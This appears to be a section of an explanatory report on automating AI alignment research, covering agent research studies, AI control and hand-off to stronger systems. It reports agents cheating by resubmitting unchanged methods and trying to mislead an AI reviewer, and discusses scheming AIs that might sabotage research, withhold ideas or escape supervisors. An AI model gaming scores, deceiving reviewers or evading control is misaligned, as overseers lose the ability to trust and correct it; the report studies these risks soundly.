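A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in a few it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, though later models may not. In separate research, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a concern for a strategy that depends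 on large teams.

### Research without a score to improve

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments. The researchers then asked the papers' authors to review the results.

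The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their $3,000 budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they already had.

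Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work and might have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released more capable models, so the result may be out of date. Still, the result fits Carlsmith's distinction well, because the same model succeeded when it had a score to improve and failed when it had to judge its own progress.

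OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday.

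eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. These are the company's own preliminary measurements.

### Errors that reviewers can't see

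Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the strategy could fail even if none of the AIs tries to sabotage it. They consider a programme in which each generation of AIs helps people estimate whether the next is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aim.

As with a pivotal act, nobody can safely test this directly, so the estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People then have to judge how much each piece of evidence shows, and they may be consistently bad at this.

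Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training rewards AIs for research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer thinks to look for, and they may produce too much work for anyone to review carefully.

Sound results can also lead to a false conclusion if people combine them wrongly. Suppose people initially think a new model has a 50% chance of scheming. They then see ten studies with reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and so provide no more evidence than one would, the chance is still 33%. AIs that share their training and much of their design are especially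 likely to produce studies with the same hidden weakness.

In most sciences, later experiments would expose such a mistake. In alignment, a company might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is the hardest to judge, but he doubts that an alignment MVP requires major conceptual advances. He is cautiously optimistic that a lot of empirical work would be enough, much as someone could build an AI physicist without first doing much physics. He also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies need ways to judge difficult work in many other fields.

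But Carlsmith concedes that somebody would still have to combine the evidence into a judgement that the AI is safe, which is the task Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. His answer therefore works only if people can do this task well without much help from AIs they don't yet trust.

### Handing over to stronger systems

Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP, which people may still supervise, from "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and good. They then depend on the AIs' motives, just as the operators of a task AGI would. Control can give people time and useful research before hand-off, but that research has to provide good reasons to trust the AIs.

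Control may also stop working too early. An AI clever enough to do the important research might already be clever enough to escape its supervisors or spoil the work. Carlsmith sees three ways around this:

- The first AIs that can do the research may not be schemers. They could work on short, limited tasks without having any long-term goals of their own.
- They may be schemers by default, but people may learn to detect or prevent it.
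- People may get useful research even from schemers for a while, if they can check the work thoroughly and prevent the AIs from doing serious harm.

Carlsmith finds the third option frightening and thinks that people heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. A scheming AI might also withhold its best ideas, and checking the work it submits wouldn't reveal them. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he wrote that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power is extremely dangerous. If people have to do this with early generations of AI, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

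The handover also has to succeed repeatedly. If each safety assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned model, the chance of at least one error in ten generations would be about 40%. One error could corrupt all later assessments, because the misaligned model would help to produce them. Smaller steps between generations should make each assessment easier but would require more of them. One of these generations would still involve Yudkowsky's first critical try.

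OpenAI wants to keep working towards AIs that develop their own successors, but acknowledged in September that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

### Whether there would be enough time

Careful supervision takes time, and a company that checks its AIs' work may fall behind one that doesn't. Carlsmith's main answer is that automated safety research can be done quickly and at scale, so it might keep up with automated research into more powerful AI. But research into more powerful AI has more scores to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect safety research to slow down, because some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Experiments on those faults would take far longer than the half-hour training runs in their study.

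Carlsmith therefore considers restraint extremely important even if the automation succeeds, and thinks it would be very dangerous to rush the safety research while AI was improving very quickly. He worries that people won't manage a long global pause, which is one reason he wants to prepare for having little time. He also mentions using AI to help develop brain emulation, so that uploaded people could do the research. This is close to Arbital's upload example, and he expects it would also require significant restraint.

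Some people inside the companies want more time as well. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI was still aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Slowing down one model doesn't necessarily leave more computing power for safety research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.
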